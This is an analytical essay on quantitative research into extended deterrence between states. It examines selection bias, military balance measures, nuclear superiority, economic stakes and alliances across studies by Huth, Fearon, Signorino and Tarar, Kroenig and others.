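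As the classical theory would predict, more trade goes with more success in the full equation (a coefficient of 0.98, with a standard error of 0.45), though the simple correlation is almost zero, at 0.02. Under the selection argument, trade should go with failure, because it has the strongest correlation of the four with the defender's decision to fight, at 0.45, so challengers had good reason to take it seriously when choosing their crises. Signorino and Tarar also find that defenders are more willing to fight for important trading partners, but they use the same crises, so this is not independent confirmation.

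Fearon suggests that the trade result is either an accident or a sign that challengers systematically ignored trade ties. He would be surprised if four crude measures revealed such a consistent mistake, because leaders in a particular crisis know far more than those measures can capture.

This reasoning risks explaining any result. If a known factor is associated with failure, one can say that challengers took it into account, and if it is associated with success, that they missed it. To keep the theory testable, an analyst has to decide before looking at the outcome what the challenger knew, preferably from evidence such as diplomatic reports or intelligence estimates. The date a fact became public is only a rough guide. Even Fearon's main *ex post* measure, the balance of forces at the point of conflict, can include troops who were there before the crisis began.

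### What statistical corrections can do

Researchers often acknowledge selection by saying that their findings hold only for the crises in their sample. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, explains why this isn't enough. If a medical trial includes only men, its results may not apply to women, but they can still be right about men. When selection is related to the outcome itself, however, the conclusions can be wrong even for the cases in the sample. In the worked example, an analyst who pooled the 130 challenges would correctly report that the more credible threats failed more often, but would be wrong to conclude that a less credible threat would have stopped more of those same challengers.

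A standard statistical remedy estimates two equations together, one for whether a case enters the sample and another for how it turns out. It allows for unmeasured influences on both, such as a leader's determination. Signorino used artificial data to compare this method with a strategic model of the kind Signorino and Tarar later applied to the 58 crises. Leaving out what the challenger expects the defender to do caused larger errors than leaving out the shared unmeasured influences. The standard remedy did better only when governments knew almost nothing about each other's preferences.

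Signorino and Tarar's strategic model starts at the challenger's decision to attack, which leaves out the earlier decisions to threaten and to respond to the threat. They accept that selection may therefore affect their results, and they suspect it influenced their finding that challengers are more willing to fight defenders allied with the protégé. Modeling the earlier decisions too would require data on many more outcomes, including challenges that governments considered but never made.

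In *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019) tested the usual estimation methods on artificial data from a standard crisis-signaling game. The methods often failed to recover the values that had generated the data, and larger samples did not fix this. One reason is that the same payoffs in such a game can produce several equilibria, or consistent patterns of behavior. Their three alternative methods performed better, but they applied these methods to economic sanctions, not military crises.

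HCSS concludes that regressions on large collections of crises cannot escape selection bias. That is true of any data in which governments choose their own crises. Signorino points out that some selection is always present because every decision follows from earlier ones, but how much it matters depends on how closely those decisions are related. Fearon recommends predicting how selection should affect the results and testing those predictions, instead of trying to remove the selection. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* takes a similar approach, with hypotheses about power and alliances that allow for prior beliefs nobody can observe. Danilovic finds that alliances are a more reliable guide to behavior than researchers had assumed.

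## Measuring the military balance

Huth measured the military balance with three ratios and a yes-or-no variable for whether the defender had nuclear weapons. Each ratio divides the forces of the defender and protégé by those of the challenger, so a ratio of 1 means parity and 0.5 means the challenger's forces are twice as large. The definitions in the table follow Signorino and Tarar, who reuse Huth's data.

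| Ratio | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Ground troops at forward positions who can reach the scene of battle at once | Aircraft, warships, terrain, and the quality of the troops |
| Short-term | Standing ground and air forces and the first class of trained reserves | Navies, and whether other commitments tie the troops down |
| Long-term | A state's share of the world's military personnel and spending, multiplied by the sum of its shares of steel production, industrial fuel use, urban population and total population | How soon a state could turn these resources into armies, and whether its people would bear a long war |

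The multiplication in the long-term ratio favors large states. Suppose a challenger has 10 percent of the world total on every item, while the defender and the protégé have 5 percent each. The challenger scores 10 × 40 = 400, and the defender and protégé score 5 × 20 = 100 each. Adding their two scores, as the definition suggests, gives a ratio of 200/400 = 0.5, even though the two sides have equal resources.

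Entering plain ratios into an equation also gives some doublings more weight than others. If a defender with half the challenger's troops doubles its force, its ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. If it doubles its force again, the ratio rises from 1 to 2, so the second doubling counts twice as much as the first. The average short-term ratio in the 58 crises is about 1.2, but only 19 crises are above it, because a few very lopsided cases pull the average up. An analyst can take the logarithm of the ratio, which gives every doubling the same weight, and check whether the results change.

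The nuclear variable is cruder still. It ignores the size of the defender's arsenal, and it ignores whether the challenger has nuclear weapons too.

### Denying a quick victory

Huth's explanation starts with the kinds of attack a challenger might plan, drawn from John Mearsheimer's work on conventional deterrence. A challenger with limited aims tries to seize some territory before the defender can react. In a blitzkrieg, the challenger tries to defeat the opposing army in one rapid offensive. In a war of attrition, each side wears the other down until one can't continue. Military planners generally prefer to attack and badly want to avoid attrition, so a challenger is most tempted when it expects to win quickly and with few losses.

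Troops already at the scene can stop a quick seizure of territory, and reserves who arrive within weeks or months can halt a larger offensive. Industrial capacity and a large population help only in a long war, so they do little to deter a challenger that expects a quick victory. Huth therefore predicted that the immediate and short-term balances would matter more than the long-term one.

The same reasoning appears in current debates about Taiwan. *Threading the Needle* (2025) cites a 2021 argument by Elbridge Colby, who later became US undersecretary of defense for policy. Colby wrote that China could use local superiority to seize the island, and that Taiwan's partners might then think the seizure too difficult, costly and risky to reverse.

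Huth's 1988 study found, as he had predicted, that deterrence succeeded significantly more often when the immediate and short-term balances favored the defender. He could not distinguish the effect of the long-term balance from zero. Fearon later refitted Huth's preferred equation with the nuclear variable added. In that equation, raising the defender's forces from half the challenger's to parity multiplies the odds of success by about 1.9 for the immediate balance and 2.4 for the short-term balance.

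Both estimates only just pass the usual significance test, and the one for the immediate balance depends on which other variables are in the equation. Its coefficient falls from 1.28 to 0.86 (standard error 0.48) in an equation that controls for whether a minor power was challenging a major one and whether the two sides had faced each other in an earlier crisis.

The long-term balance may also matter in a way Huth did not expect. Using a model of both governments' decisions, Signorino and Tarar find that challengers are more willing to fight when the long-term balance favors the defender. They suggest that a challenger may prefer to fight a state with large untapped resources before that state turns them into military power. Many German officials reasoned this way about Russia before 1914. Signorino and Tarar add that a selection effect could also produce the result.

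### Minor powers against major powers

Fearon noticed that the short-term balance mostly separates crises in which a minor power challenged a major-power defender from all the others. The ratio is above average in 15 of those 20 crises, but in only 4 of the other 38.

Deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises, compared with 16 of the other 38, or 42 percent. Fearon gives the second rate as 16 of 34, or 47 percent, which slightly understates the contrast. The 34 is a misprint, because removing 20 crises from 58 leaves 38, and the test statistic he reports, 12.4, also fits 38.

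Fearon's lists of cases make it possible to separate the short-term balance from the status of the two sides:

| Type of crisis | Successes when the short-term balance was above average | Successes in the other crises |
|---|---|---|
| Minor-power challenger, major-power defender | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| All other crises | 2 of 4 | 14 of 34 |
| Total | 16 of 19 | 18 of 39 |

Most of the apparent effect of a strong short-term balance comes from who was facing whom. Across all the crises, the success rate is 84 percent with a strong short-term balance and 46 percent without one. Within each type of crisis the difference is much smaller, and some of the groups have only four or five cases. In Fearon's own regression, the type of crisis is the only significant factor when he enters it alongside Huth's measures of military strength.

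Huth could answer that a major power is a strong one, so the pattern still shows that strength deters. Fearon answers with the choice-of-issue argument that minor powers knew from the start that they were weaker, and challenged major powers only where they doubted the major power would care enough to fight.

Several of the cases fit this explanation. When Libya threatened to intervene again in Chad in 1983, France had withdrawn its troops and had chosen not to resist an earlier Libyan advance. When Turkey threatened Syria in 1957, Syria had only recently moved closer to the Soviet Union, so it was unclear how far Soviet support would go. The two failures, both in 1964 and 1965, are North Vietnam's challenge to South Vietnam and Indonesia's challenge to Malaysia, which Britain defended. The evidence suggests that North Vietnam did expect the United States to resist.

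Fearon also argues that if minor powers often misjudged the balance, they should sometimes resist a major power's challenge and then realize their mistake. The data contain only one crisis in which a major power challenged a minor-power defender, when Italy challenged Turkey in 1911. This is weak evidence, because the data cover only states that protect others, and minor powers have fewer protégés.

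He mentions another possible reason why minor powers back down so often. Their leaders may suffer less at home for retreating, which would make it worthwhile to probe even when they expect resistance.

The immediate balance includes any forces the defender sends after the challenge. A challenger may be responding to the added strength or to the willingness to fight that the deployment shows, and the ratio can't separate the two.

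### Two Soviet-Japanese crises

Two border crises between the Soviet Union and Japan nearly isolate the effect of local forces. In June 1937 Soviet troops captured islands in a branch of the Amur River, on the border with Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in northeast China. Japan demanded that they leave and sent enough troops, including divisions of its elite Kwantung Army, to match the Soviet force. The Soviet troops withdrew.

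In July 1938 Soviet troops occupied Changkufeng, a strategic hill on the disputed border between the Soviet Union, Korea and Manchukuo. Japan was now at war in China and committed only 10,000 men against 20,000 Soviet troops. This time they stayed, and the two sides fought.

| | 1937 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate balance, Japan to the Soviet Union | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Short-term balance | 0.43 | 0.36 |
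| Outcome | Soviet withdrawal | War |

Signorino and Tarar call the pair a kind of natural experiment because nearly all the other variables in their model had the same values in both years. They refitted the model without these two crises and then used it to predict them. It predicted that deterrence would almost certainly succeed in 1937 and put the chance of war in 1938 at 97 percent. It also implied that Japan could probably have deterred war in 1938 by matching the Soviet troops, but that if it had relied on overall strength, it would have needed forces about one and a half times those of the Soviet Union.

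The comparison supports Huth's claim about forces on the spot, but the war in China complicates it. Several historians argue that Japan limited its deployment because it did not want a wider war with the Soviet Union while it was fighting in China. The smaller force was easier to beat, but it may also have shown the Soviets that Japan was less willing to fight. One of these historians, Martin Blumenson, also speculates that the Soviets timed their challenge for when Japan was busy elsewhere. If so, the war in China helped cause both the challenge and the weak response.

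Blumenson thinks the Soviets were unprepared for a full-scale war and would have backed down had Japan committed more. But the short-term ratio barely reflects Japan's predicament. It fell only from 0.43 to 0.36 because it counts all the troops a state can raise, including those it cannot spare.

### When more troops make war more likely

Adding forces doesn't always make war less likely. A defender that is far too weak will usually give way, so there is no war even though deterrence fails. If it becomes strong enough to fight but not to discourage the challenger, war becomes more likely. Signorino and Tarar estimate the probabilities for three hypothetical crises in which few other factors favor the defender. All three force ratios have the same value within each crisis.

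| Force ratios | Defender's nuclear weapons | Challenger holds back | Defender gives way | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.75 | No | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 1.25 | No | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 1.25 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The stronger cases also have somewhat more trade and more arms transfers between defender and protégé, so force ratios alone don't explain the differences between cases. The percentages are far too precise for a model fitted to 58 crises. The general pattern is still plausible, and an ordinary logit could not have detected it.

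The force ratio needed for deterrence depends on the other factors, so a ratio taken from one crisis can be badly wrong for another. In the weakest of the three cases, the defender and protégé would need nearly twice the challenger's troops at the front, or more than three times its short-term forces, to deter it with high probability. In the strongest case, they would need slightly more than parity at the front, or about one and a half times the challenger's short-term forces.

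### Nuclear weapons and the choice of issue

Huth originally expected a defender's nuclear weapons to make no difference to whether deterrence succeeded. He thought the political, military and ethical objections to using them to protect another state, especially against an opponent without any, were so serious that challengers would not believe the threat. His 1988 analysis seemed to confirm this, but it included too few nuclear-armed defenders to settle the matter.

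Huth changed his conclusion in 1990, after altering the equation so that the effects of some factors could depend on others. He now found that a defender's nuclear weapons significantly improved its chance of success. He suggested that psychological biases may make leaders find nuclear threats more believable than they should.

Fearon reaches a similar result by looking only at crises after the Second World War. Deterrence succeeded in 12 of the 15 crises in which the defender had nuclear weapons, and in 2 of the 9 in which it did not. Among these 24 crises, nuclear status correlates more strongly with success (0.57) than any other variable in Huth's preferred equation. The correlation for the immediate balance is only 0.08.

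Fearon doubts that fear of nuclear attack explains the difference between nuclear-armed defenders and others. A nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to stop in at most two crises, over Berlin in 1948 and over the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55. He again attributes the difference to the choice of issue, since challengers tended to test nuclear powers over distant or minor interests. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine others. In at least six of the nine crises without a nuclear-armed defender, the challenger thought from the start that resistance was fairly likely.

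Nuclear weapons and major-power status also almost coincide in these data. By Fearon's classification, all 15 nuclear-armed defenders were major powers. The only major power among the nine other defenders was China, which appears twice (1950 and 1964–1965) and succeeded once. The rest were states such as Portugal, Greece and Egypt. The higher success rate of nuclear-armed defenders (12 of 15, against 2 of 9) could therefore reflect a general difference between major and minor powers, and the 24 crises contain too little information to tell.

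Studying only great powers reduces this problem. Huth, Christopher Gelpi and D. Scott Bennett did so in *The Escalation of Great Power Militarized Disputes* (1993), using 97 deterrence encounters from 1816 to 1984. Signorino and Tarar list it among the studies concluding that nuclear weapons make deterrence more likely to succeed. Opportunistic challenges by minor powers can't explain that result, but great powers can also avoid challenging a nuclear-armed rival over its most important interests.

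Signorino and Tarar give nuclear weapons a larger direct role in the 1948 Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union had ten times as many troops in position to fight over the city and about three times the short-term forces, but their model still correctly predicts that deterrence would succeed. When they change only the nuclear variable, the model predicts that the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin.

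Historians are less sure. Richard Betts considers the American nuclear threats vague and their effect unclear. John Lewis Gaddis points out that the B-29 bombers the United States sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis couldn't carry nuclear weapons. The model doesn't settle this, because its estimate of nuclear weapons' effect comes from the other crises. If that estimate partly reflects major-power status or the choice of issue, the prediction for Berlin does too.

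### Does a larger arsenal help?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that having more nuclear weapons than the opponent gives a state an advantage. In a nuclear crisis, each side tries to make the other back down by accepting a growing risk of a war that neither wants, a contest known as brinkmanship. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in such a war, so it can accept more risk and should win more often.

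Kroenig tests whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps states in crises, using 52 observations that each record how one nuclear-armed state fared against another. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, and states with the smaller one 15 percent of the time. A conventional advantage helped when Kroenig included states without nuclear weapons, but the effect disappeared among nuclear-armed states alone.

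*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), in the same journal issue, reported that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed with compellent threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and because the consequences for the attacker would be so severe that the threat is hard to believe when the attacker's survival isn't at stake. They allow that nuclear weapons may still help with deterrence, so their result doesn't contradict Fearon's count.

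The two sides then argued in a series of blog posts. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the side with nuclear superiority won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. The comparison is misleading because, by their own table, the inferior side won alone in only two of the other ten crises, and the remaining eight had no winner. Kroenig made a similar reply, counting 11 crises in which a superior state achieved its goals and 4 in which an inferior one did. The additional win for the superior side appears to be the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969, which Kroenig recoded from a stalemate to a Soviet victory.

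Sechser and Fuhrmann's objection to the sample size is stronger. The 20 crises contain 26 pairs of opponents, and Kroenig enters each pair twice, once from each side, which gives 52 observations. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. Kroenig answers that the participant is the standard unit of analysis in this research, since both sides or neither may achieve their goals. That is a good reason to record both results, but it doesn't make them independent. The 20 crises therefore can't support conclusions as firm as 52 independent observations could.

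Kroenig also disagrees with Sechser and Fuhrmann about whether to count allies' arsenals. In the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States and its allies. Because Kroenig compares states in pairs, the Soviet Union counts as superior to Britain and France, and the crisis produces four observations that support the theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann find that the effect of superiority disappears when they include allies' arsenals. Kroenig objects that allies don't always act together, citing the 1956 Suez crisis, when the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. Kroenig adds that the results hold after removing every state with a nuclear-armed protector.

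Both examples are sound, so a single rule for counting allies' weapons will misrepresent some crises. A better measure would count an ally's weapons only where there is evidence that the ally supported the state in that dispute.

Some of the victories may also have little to do with nuclear coercion. In the Congo in 1964, the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers, who rescued hostages from Soviet-supported rebels. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had made no demand and the Soviets made no concession. He replies that the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and that it is safer to include every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

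Kroenig attacks Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because some of their results imply that weaker states make more successful threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann respond that researchers should judge data by how it was collected, not by whether the findings are surprising. They are right about the principle, though a surprising result is still a good reason to check the coding.

Later research has weakened the case that nuclear superiority affects crisis outcomes. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, argues that warhead counts are a poor measure because the balance also depends on other military capabilities and on what leaders believe about it. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* cites a year when the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads but had loaded barely half of them on delivery vehicles. It also reports that when Logan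 reevaluated Kroenig's models, nuclear superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes.

Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps have neglected how states select themselves into crises. If states can stay out of a crisis, those that enter it tend to be well matched in capability and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner and the outcome depends on signals during the crisis. On this view, the military balance may matter even if the data show no clear advantage, because it may already have influenced which states entered the crisis.

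Even if superiority brings better terms, it may not make a state safer. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs, 2026) presents a model in which greater nuclear capability clearly improves security only under narrow conditions. For example, if greater capability increases the advantage of striking first, it may win a state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

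### Military strength before a crisis begins

If military strength works mainly by discouraging challenges, its effect should appear in data that include years without a crisis. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) uses such data for 161 countries over 75 years to compare each country's military spending with its later involvement in armed conflict, controlling for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends and recent fighting.

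Higher military spending has no significant effect on conflict in the short run, but a 12 percent increase is associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26 percent of the years observed, so this is a fall of only about half a percentage point. Governments also spend more when they expect a war, so this estimate may understate the benefit.

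Most of the decline is in civil conflict. Benmelech and Monteiro find no discernible effect on wars between states in the country data. They also study pairs of countries and find no significant effect on direct conflict between them. They find a reduction only when they include indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11 percent rise in the pair's combined spending is then associated with a 5.3 percent lower probability of conflict ten years later. This estimate is based on 61 conflicts.

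These results give little support to the idea that higher spending prevents wars between states, but they are not a close test of Huth's or Fearon's argument. The analysis of pairs uses the two countries' combined spending, which rises whether the stronger or the weaker one is arming. It therefore does not measure the ratio of one country's spending to the other's, or where either side has put its troops.

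## Weighing what the defender has at stake

A strong army deters a challenger only if the challenger thinks the defender would use it, and that depends partly on what the defender would lose by giving way. *The calculus of deterrence* (Russett, 2015) is a reprint of the 1963 article that began the statistical work. Russett argues that standing firm makes sense for the defender only if the likely gains, allowing for the chance of war and the damage it would do, outweigh the losses from retreat.

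A defender with more at stake will stand firm at worse odds. Suppose the defender values a war at −30, a successful threat at 0, and the loss of its protégé at −10. It should then stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the challenger will back down is above two thirds. If it values the loss of its protégé at −20, a chance above one third is enough.

Nobody can observe these losses directly, so analysts have to use trade figures, maps and arms deliveries to infer how much a government cares.

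### The early results on economic ties

Russett examined 17 crises between 1935 and 1961 in which a major power openly threatened a smaller state and a defender had indicated it would protect that state. He counted deterrence as successful if it prevented an attack without the defender having to use force. It failed in 11 of the 17 crises. In the six successes, economic ties between the defender and the smaller state seemed to matter most, and military superiority did not explain the outcomes. With only six successes, though, several factors could look important by chance.

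In 1984, Huth and Russett found something similar in a study of 54 cases. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the protégé. But when deterrence failed, these ties did not predict whether the defender would fight. Only an alliance and the protégé's military value did. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that ties deter because they show the challenger that the defender will fight.

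Some independent evidence suggests that trade and distance affect willingness to fight. Huth and Russett cite a 1976 study by Russett and Miroslav Nincic, which found that the American public was more supportive of military help to countries that were nearby or traded heavily with the United States. The study covers public opinion in only one democracy and doesn't show what governments do in a crisis.

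Huth's 1988 study then tested three measures of the defender's interest and three of the challenger's, and found that none had an effect distinguishable from zero. According to Fearon, Huth suspected that this was because the new equation also included the defender's bargaining behavior. How a defender responds to a challenge is probably a better sign of its interest than its trade statistics are.

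If Huth is right, the null result doesn't show that stakes are unimportant. A defender that cares more may bargain differently, and an equation that holds bargaining constant leaves out any effect that stakes have through bargaining. Danilovic and Clare (2023) return to this problem in *Exogenous factors and the crisis bargaining process*, where they ask whether bargaining changes the expected effects of power, the issue in dispute and the type of government.

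Poor measurement is another reason to be cautious. Huth and Russett admitted in 1984 that economic and political-military ties were probably among their worst-measured variables, and that random errors would make the ties look less important than they were. Suppose a defender's true interest correlates at 0.4 with success, and trade correlates at 0.5 with true interest. If the errors are random, trade will correlate at only about 0.2 with success, too small to be statistically significant in 58 crises.

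### Distance, trade and arms

One way to judge each of these measures is to check whether it correlates with both fighting and failed threats, as Fearon argues a good measure of stakes should.

| Measure | Definition | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 failures) | Correlation with the threat succeeding (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | Defender and protégé share a border or lie across a short stretch of water | 0.44 | −0.17 |
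| Trade | Protégé's share of the defender's foreign trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms transfers | Defender's share of the protégé's arms imports | −0.20 | 0.14 |

With 24 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Contiguity and trade meet that threshold as predictors of fighting, but arms transfers do not.

Contiguity fits the theory best, since defenders fight for their neighbors and threats on behalf of neighbors fail somewhat more often. The evidence that these threats fail more often is weak, because the coefficient for contiguity in Fearon's full equation is −2.11, with a standard error of 1.75. Signorino and Tarar tried a stricter measure that counts only land borders, and contiguity does not appear in their final model, which leaves out the insignificant variables. A defender may also fight for a neighbor because it can get there faster and with more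 troops, not because it cares more, so contiguity does not measure interest alone.

Trade is the exception to Fearon's pattern. Signorino and Tarar's model can't show whether challengers overlooked trade, because it assumes that they considered trade when estimating whether the defender would fight. The model's coefficient for trade in the defender's decision is 4.86, with a standard error of 2.58, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

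A country's share of the defender's total trade can also be a misleading measure of what the defender would lose. A large economy with many partners does only a small share of its trade with each, so a small country that supplies something irreplaceable may score as low as one whose goods the defender could easily buy elsewhere.

The more a protégé relies on the defender for weapons, the less likely the defender is to fight for it, which is the opposite of what Huth expected. In Signorino and Tarar's model, the coefficient is −1.76, with a standard error of 0.87. They share Fearon's explanation that a defender may send arms as a substitute for a commitment it doesn't want to make, and they don't think that sending arms itself makes a government less willing to fight. By sending arms, the defender can help the protégé defend itself and show some support while keeping its own troops at home.

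Fearon gives three possible examples. Portugal didn't fight India for Goa in 1961, Spain didn't fight Morocco for Western Sahara in 1975, and the Soviet Union didn't fight China for Vietnam in 1979. In each case, the defender had supplied a large share of the protégé's arms. The Soviet case is a plausible example of substitution. The other two are less convincing because Goa and Western Sahara were colonies, and a colony gets its weapons from the state that rules it, whether or not that state plans to fight for it. With only 24 failures in the data, two such cases could account for much of the correlation.

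Part of the problem may also be that the measure is defined by how much the protégé depends on the defender, which doesn't show what the defender has at stake. The trade measure does reflect the defender's stakes, because it records how much the defender depends on the protégé.

Arms can still help to deter an attack by making the protégé harder to conquer. Signorino and Tarar find that challengers value war less when the defender has supplied more of the protégé's arms. A challenger can therefore expect a heavily supplied protégé to be harder to beat but, on the historical pattern, its defender to be less likely to join in. Adding arms and trade together in one index of "interest" mixes a measure that predicts a lower chance of the defender fighting with one that predicts a higher chance.

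The defender's leaders also have something at stake at home. Signorino and Tarar find that democratic defenders are more likely to fight for their protégés. They suggest that democracies may be more loyal or that their leaders may face higher audience costs. Being more willing to fight does not necessarily make their threats more effective. In the weakest of the three hypothetical crises described earlier, where the challenger has twice the defender's forces, making the defender a democracy raises the estimated chance of war from 2 percent to 98 percent, because the challenger still attacks but the defender now fights instead of giving way.

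### Regional interests and inherent credibility

All of these measures describe the relationship between one defender and one protégé. A major power may also care about a protégé for its location. In 1961, for example, Britain cared about Kuwait partly because of its own wider position in the Persian Gulf, which figures for trade with Kuwait alone would not reflect.

Danilovic's *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001) therefore measures major powers' interests in the region where a dispute takes place. It tests whether these interests explain when immediate deterrence crises between major powers arose from 1895 to 1985, and how they ended. Regional interests have strong and statistically significant effects on both.

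Danilovic uses the term "inherent credibility" for the credibility a threat gets from interests the defender already has. Advocates of commitment theory, which dominated American strategic thought during the Cold War, instead looked for ways to make threats believable even where the United States had little at stake. They worried that giving way in one region would encourage challenges in others. One method was to manipulate risk by deliberately letting the danger of war grow until the other side gave way. Danilovic argues that the defender's existing interests limit what such tactics can achieve. If a challenger knows that the defender would lose little by retreating, it has good reason to suspect a bluff.

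Commitment theorists reasonably answer that a commitment can create a new stake. In the example at the start of this section, the defender loses 10 if it gives up the protégé. If a public promise adds another 10 to the loss from retreating, the defender will accept the same odds as one whose protégé is worth 20. Danilovic's results show that existing interests matter a great deal, but signals could still have some effect.

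The selection argument predicts that threats backed by a major power's regional interests fail more often, because challengers can usually see those interests in advance. The theory of inherent credibility predicts the opposite. Both theories imply that regional interests influence which crises occur, so the effect of those interests on whether a crisis begins can't show which theory is right.

The two arguments may apply to different situations. Fearon's data include many minor powers challenging major ones, while Danilovic studies major powers on both sides. A regional interest is also less specific than an interest in a particular protégé. The United States clearly had a large stake in East Asia in the 1950s, but China could still doubt that the Americans would fight for Quemoy and Matsu. A challenger with such doubts can learn from a firm response.

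Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that extended deterrence is more likely to fail when the protégé's fate is not vital to the defender, and that the United States should drop commitments that exceed its interests. This argument is sound for general deterrence, since visible indifference encourages challenges. It is less clearly true once a crisis has begun, because a serious counterthreat may surprise a challenger that expected the defender to stay out.

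### What the challenger wants

A protégé that is valuable to the defender is often valuable to the challenger too. In Huth and Russett's example, Western Europe was worth more to the West as a prosperous and willing ally than it would have been to the Soviet Union after a destructive conquest. Even so, Moscow might have made sacrifices to take it that it would never have made for Finland. A more valuable protégé makes the defender more willing to fight and the challenger more willing to attack, so its value alone doesn't show whether a threat will work.

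Huth's 1988 study measured the challenger's interest in the protégé by whether the two shared a border, the size of the protégé's population, and whether the protégé supplied the challenger with strategic raw materials. Huth expected each of these to make deterrence fail more often, but found no reliable effect. Fearon points out that it isn't clear why these factors measure the challenger's interest and not the defender's. Kuwait's oil, for instance, gave Iraq a reason to want the country and Britain a reason to defend it. If a factor raises both sides' stakes, its effects on deterrence may cancel out.

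Selection also affects the defender. When the challenger obviously wants the protégé badly, fewer defenders will answer with a threat, and those that do are more likely to mean it.

The challenger's form of government may matter too. Signorino and Tarar find that democratic challengers are more inclined to accept the status quo, possibly because their citizens dislike being seen as aggressors. The estimate is imprecise (coefficient 15.82, standard error 8.64). In their model, this preference makes no difference when the challenger has twice the defender's forces.

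### Judging stakes before a crisis

An analyst can best start with the specific loss the defender would suffer if the challenger got what it wanted. Could the defender replace any lost trade? Would a rival gain a position from which to threaten the defender? Could the defender's leaders survive backing down politically? The answers may differ for a border adjustment and a full conquest, so it makes sense to judge the two cases separately.

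A defender's past actions are better evidence of its interest than statements of support when an indifferent state would have had little reason to take them. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) argues that where a state puts its forces reveals its priorities, because even a superpower can't be everywhere at once. A lasting deployment on an ally's territory signals commitment. Forces kept nearby can intervene in a crisis, but they leave more doubt about whether the defender intends to use them. Huth and Russett cite an earlier study, by Herbert Tillema and John Van Wingen, in which military bases on the protégé's territory were associated with successful deterrence. Bases also improve the local balance of forces, so an analyst who counts them as evidence of interest should not treat them as fully independent evidence of strength.

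Recent changes in the defender's relationship with the state it protects deserve particular attention, because long-run averages of trade or arms sales would not show them. In 1961, for example, Britain's new arrangement with Kuwait gave Iraq reason to wonder whether Britain's interest had declined.

These signs are most useful before a challenge. If the challenger has made its threat despite clear evidence of high stakes, that evidence still suggests the defender will fight, but it is no longer a reason to expect the challenger to retreat.

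## Judging what an alliance adds

A defense treaty is the clearest advance sign of a defender's stakes, because the defender has promised in writing to fight. Yet in the crisis data, threats on behalf of allies fail more often than other threats, even though defenders seem more willing to fight for allies. Huth and Russett reported both patterns in 1984 and briefly suggested a selection effect, in which a challenger that threatens an allied state already expects the defender to respond.

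### Alliances inside a crisis

In Fearon's nine-factor equation, the coefficient for an alliance is −7.27, with a standard error of 3.33. In one hypothetical case, a minor power challenges a major power it has never faced in a crisis. Local forces are equal, the defender uses tit-for-tat without being firm-but-flexible, and the defender and its protégé are not neighbors and exchange no goods or arms. The equation puts the chance that the defender's threat succeeds at over 99 percent without an alliance and about 33 percent with one.

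The direction of this estimate is more believable than its size, because its 95 percent range runs from roughly halving the odds of success to dividing them by about a million.

Signorino and Tarar find the same pattern in the same 58 crises. In their model, an alliance makes the defender more willing to fight (coefficient 13.46, standard error 7.68), but challengers are also more willing to fight when there is an alliance (12.68, standard error 5.26). The difference for challengers is about as large as the effect of the immediate balance falling from two-to-one in the defender's favor to parity. In the strongest of their three hypothetical crises, the estimated chance that the challenger holds back falls from 76 percent to zero when an alliance is added.

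Signorino and Tarar describe their results as statistical associations, not direct causes. They do not believe that a treaty makes war more attractive to the other side, and suspect a selection effect instead.

Signorino and Tarar also consider a different selection argument, in which challengers threaten an allied state only when they expect the defender to break its promise. A firm counterthreat would then surprise the challenger and should often work. They reject this explanation because defenders in the data were more likely to fight for allies, so the challengers would have had to be systematically wrong.

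Their reply is weaker than it looks because there is little evidence that defenders fight for allies. The coefficient of 13.46 is less than twice its standard error, and Fearon's correlation between having an alliance and fighting is only 0.17, far short of statistical significance. The surprising finding that threats for allies fail more often has somewhat firmer statistical support than the expected finding that defenders fight for them.

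Danilovic found that alliances predict behavior more reliably than researchers had thought, which gives more reason to trust the expected result that defenders are more likely to fight for allies. This is compatible with the deterrence failures in the other data, because an alliance can help predict whether the defender will fight without giving much reason to expect the challenger to retreat.

### Do alliances prevent challenges?

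If selection explains the failures, alliances should also reduce the number of challenges. To test this, researchers need a clear rule for which alliances count and data that include years without a crisis.

Political scientists call two states allies only if a treaty commits them to some form of military cooperation. By this definition the United States and Israel are not allies, as Williams (2026) points out in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*. The commitments also vary. Members of a defense pact promise to help each other if attacked. In other treaties, states promise to help with an offensive war, or promise only neutrality, nonaggression or consultation.

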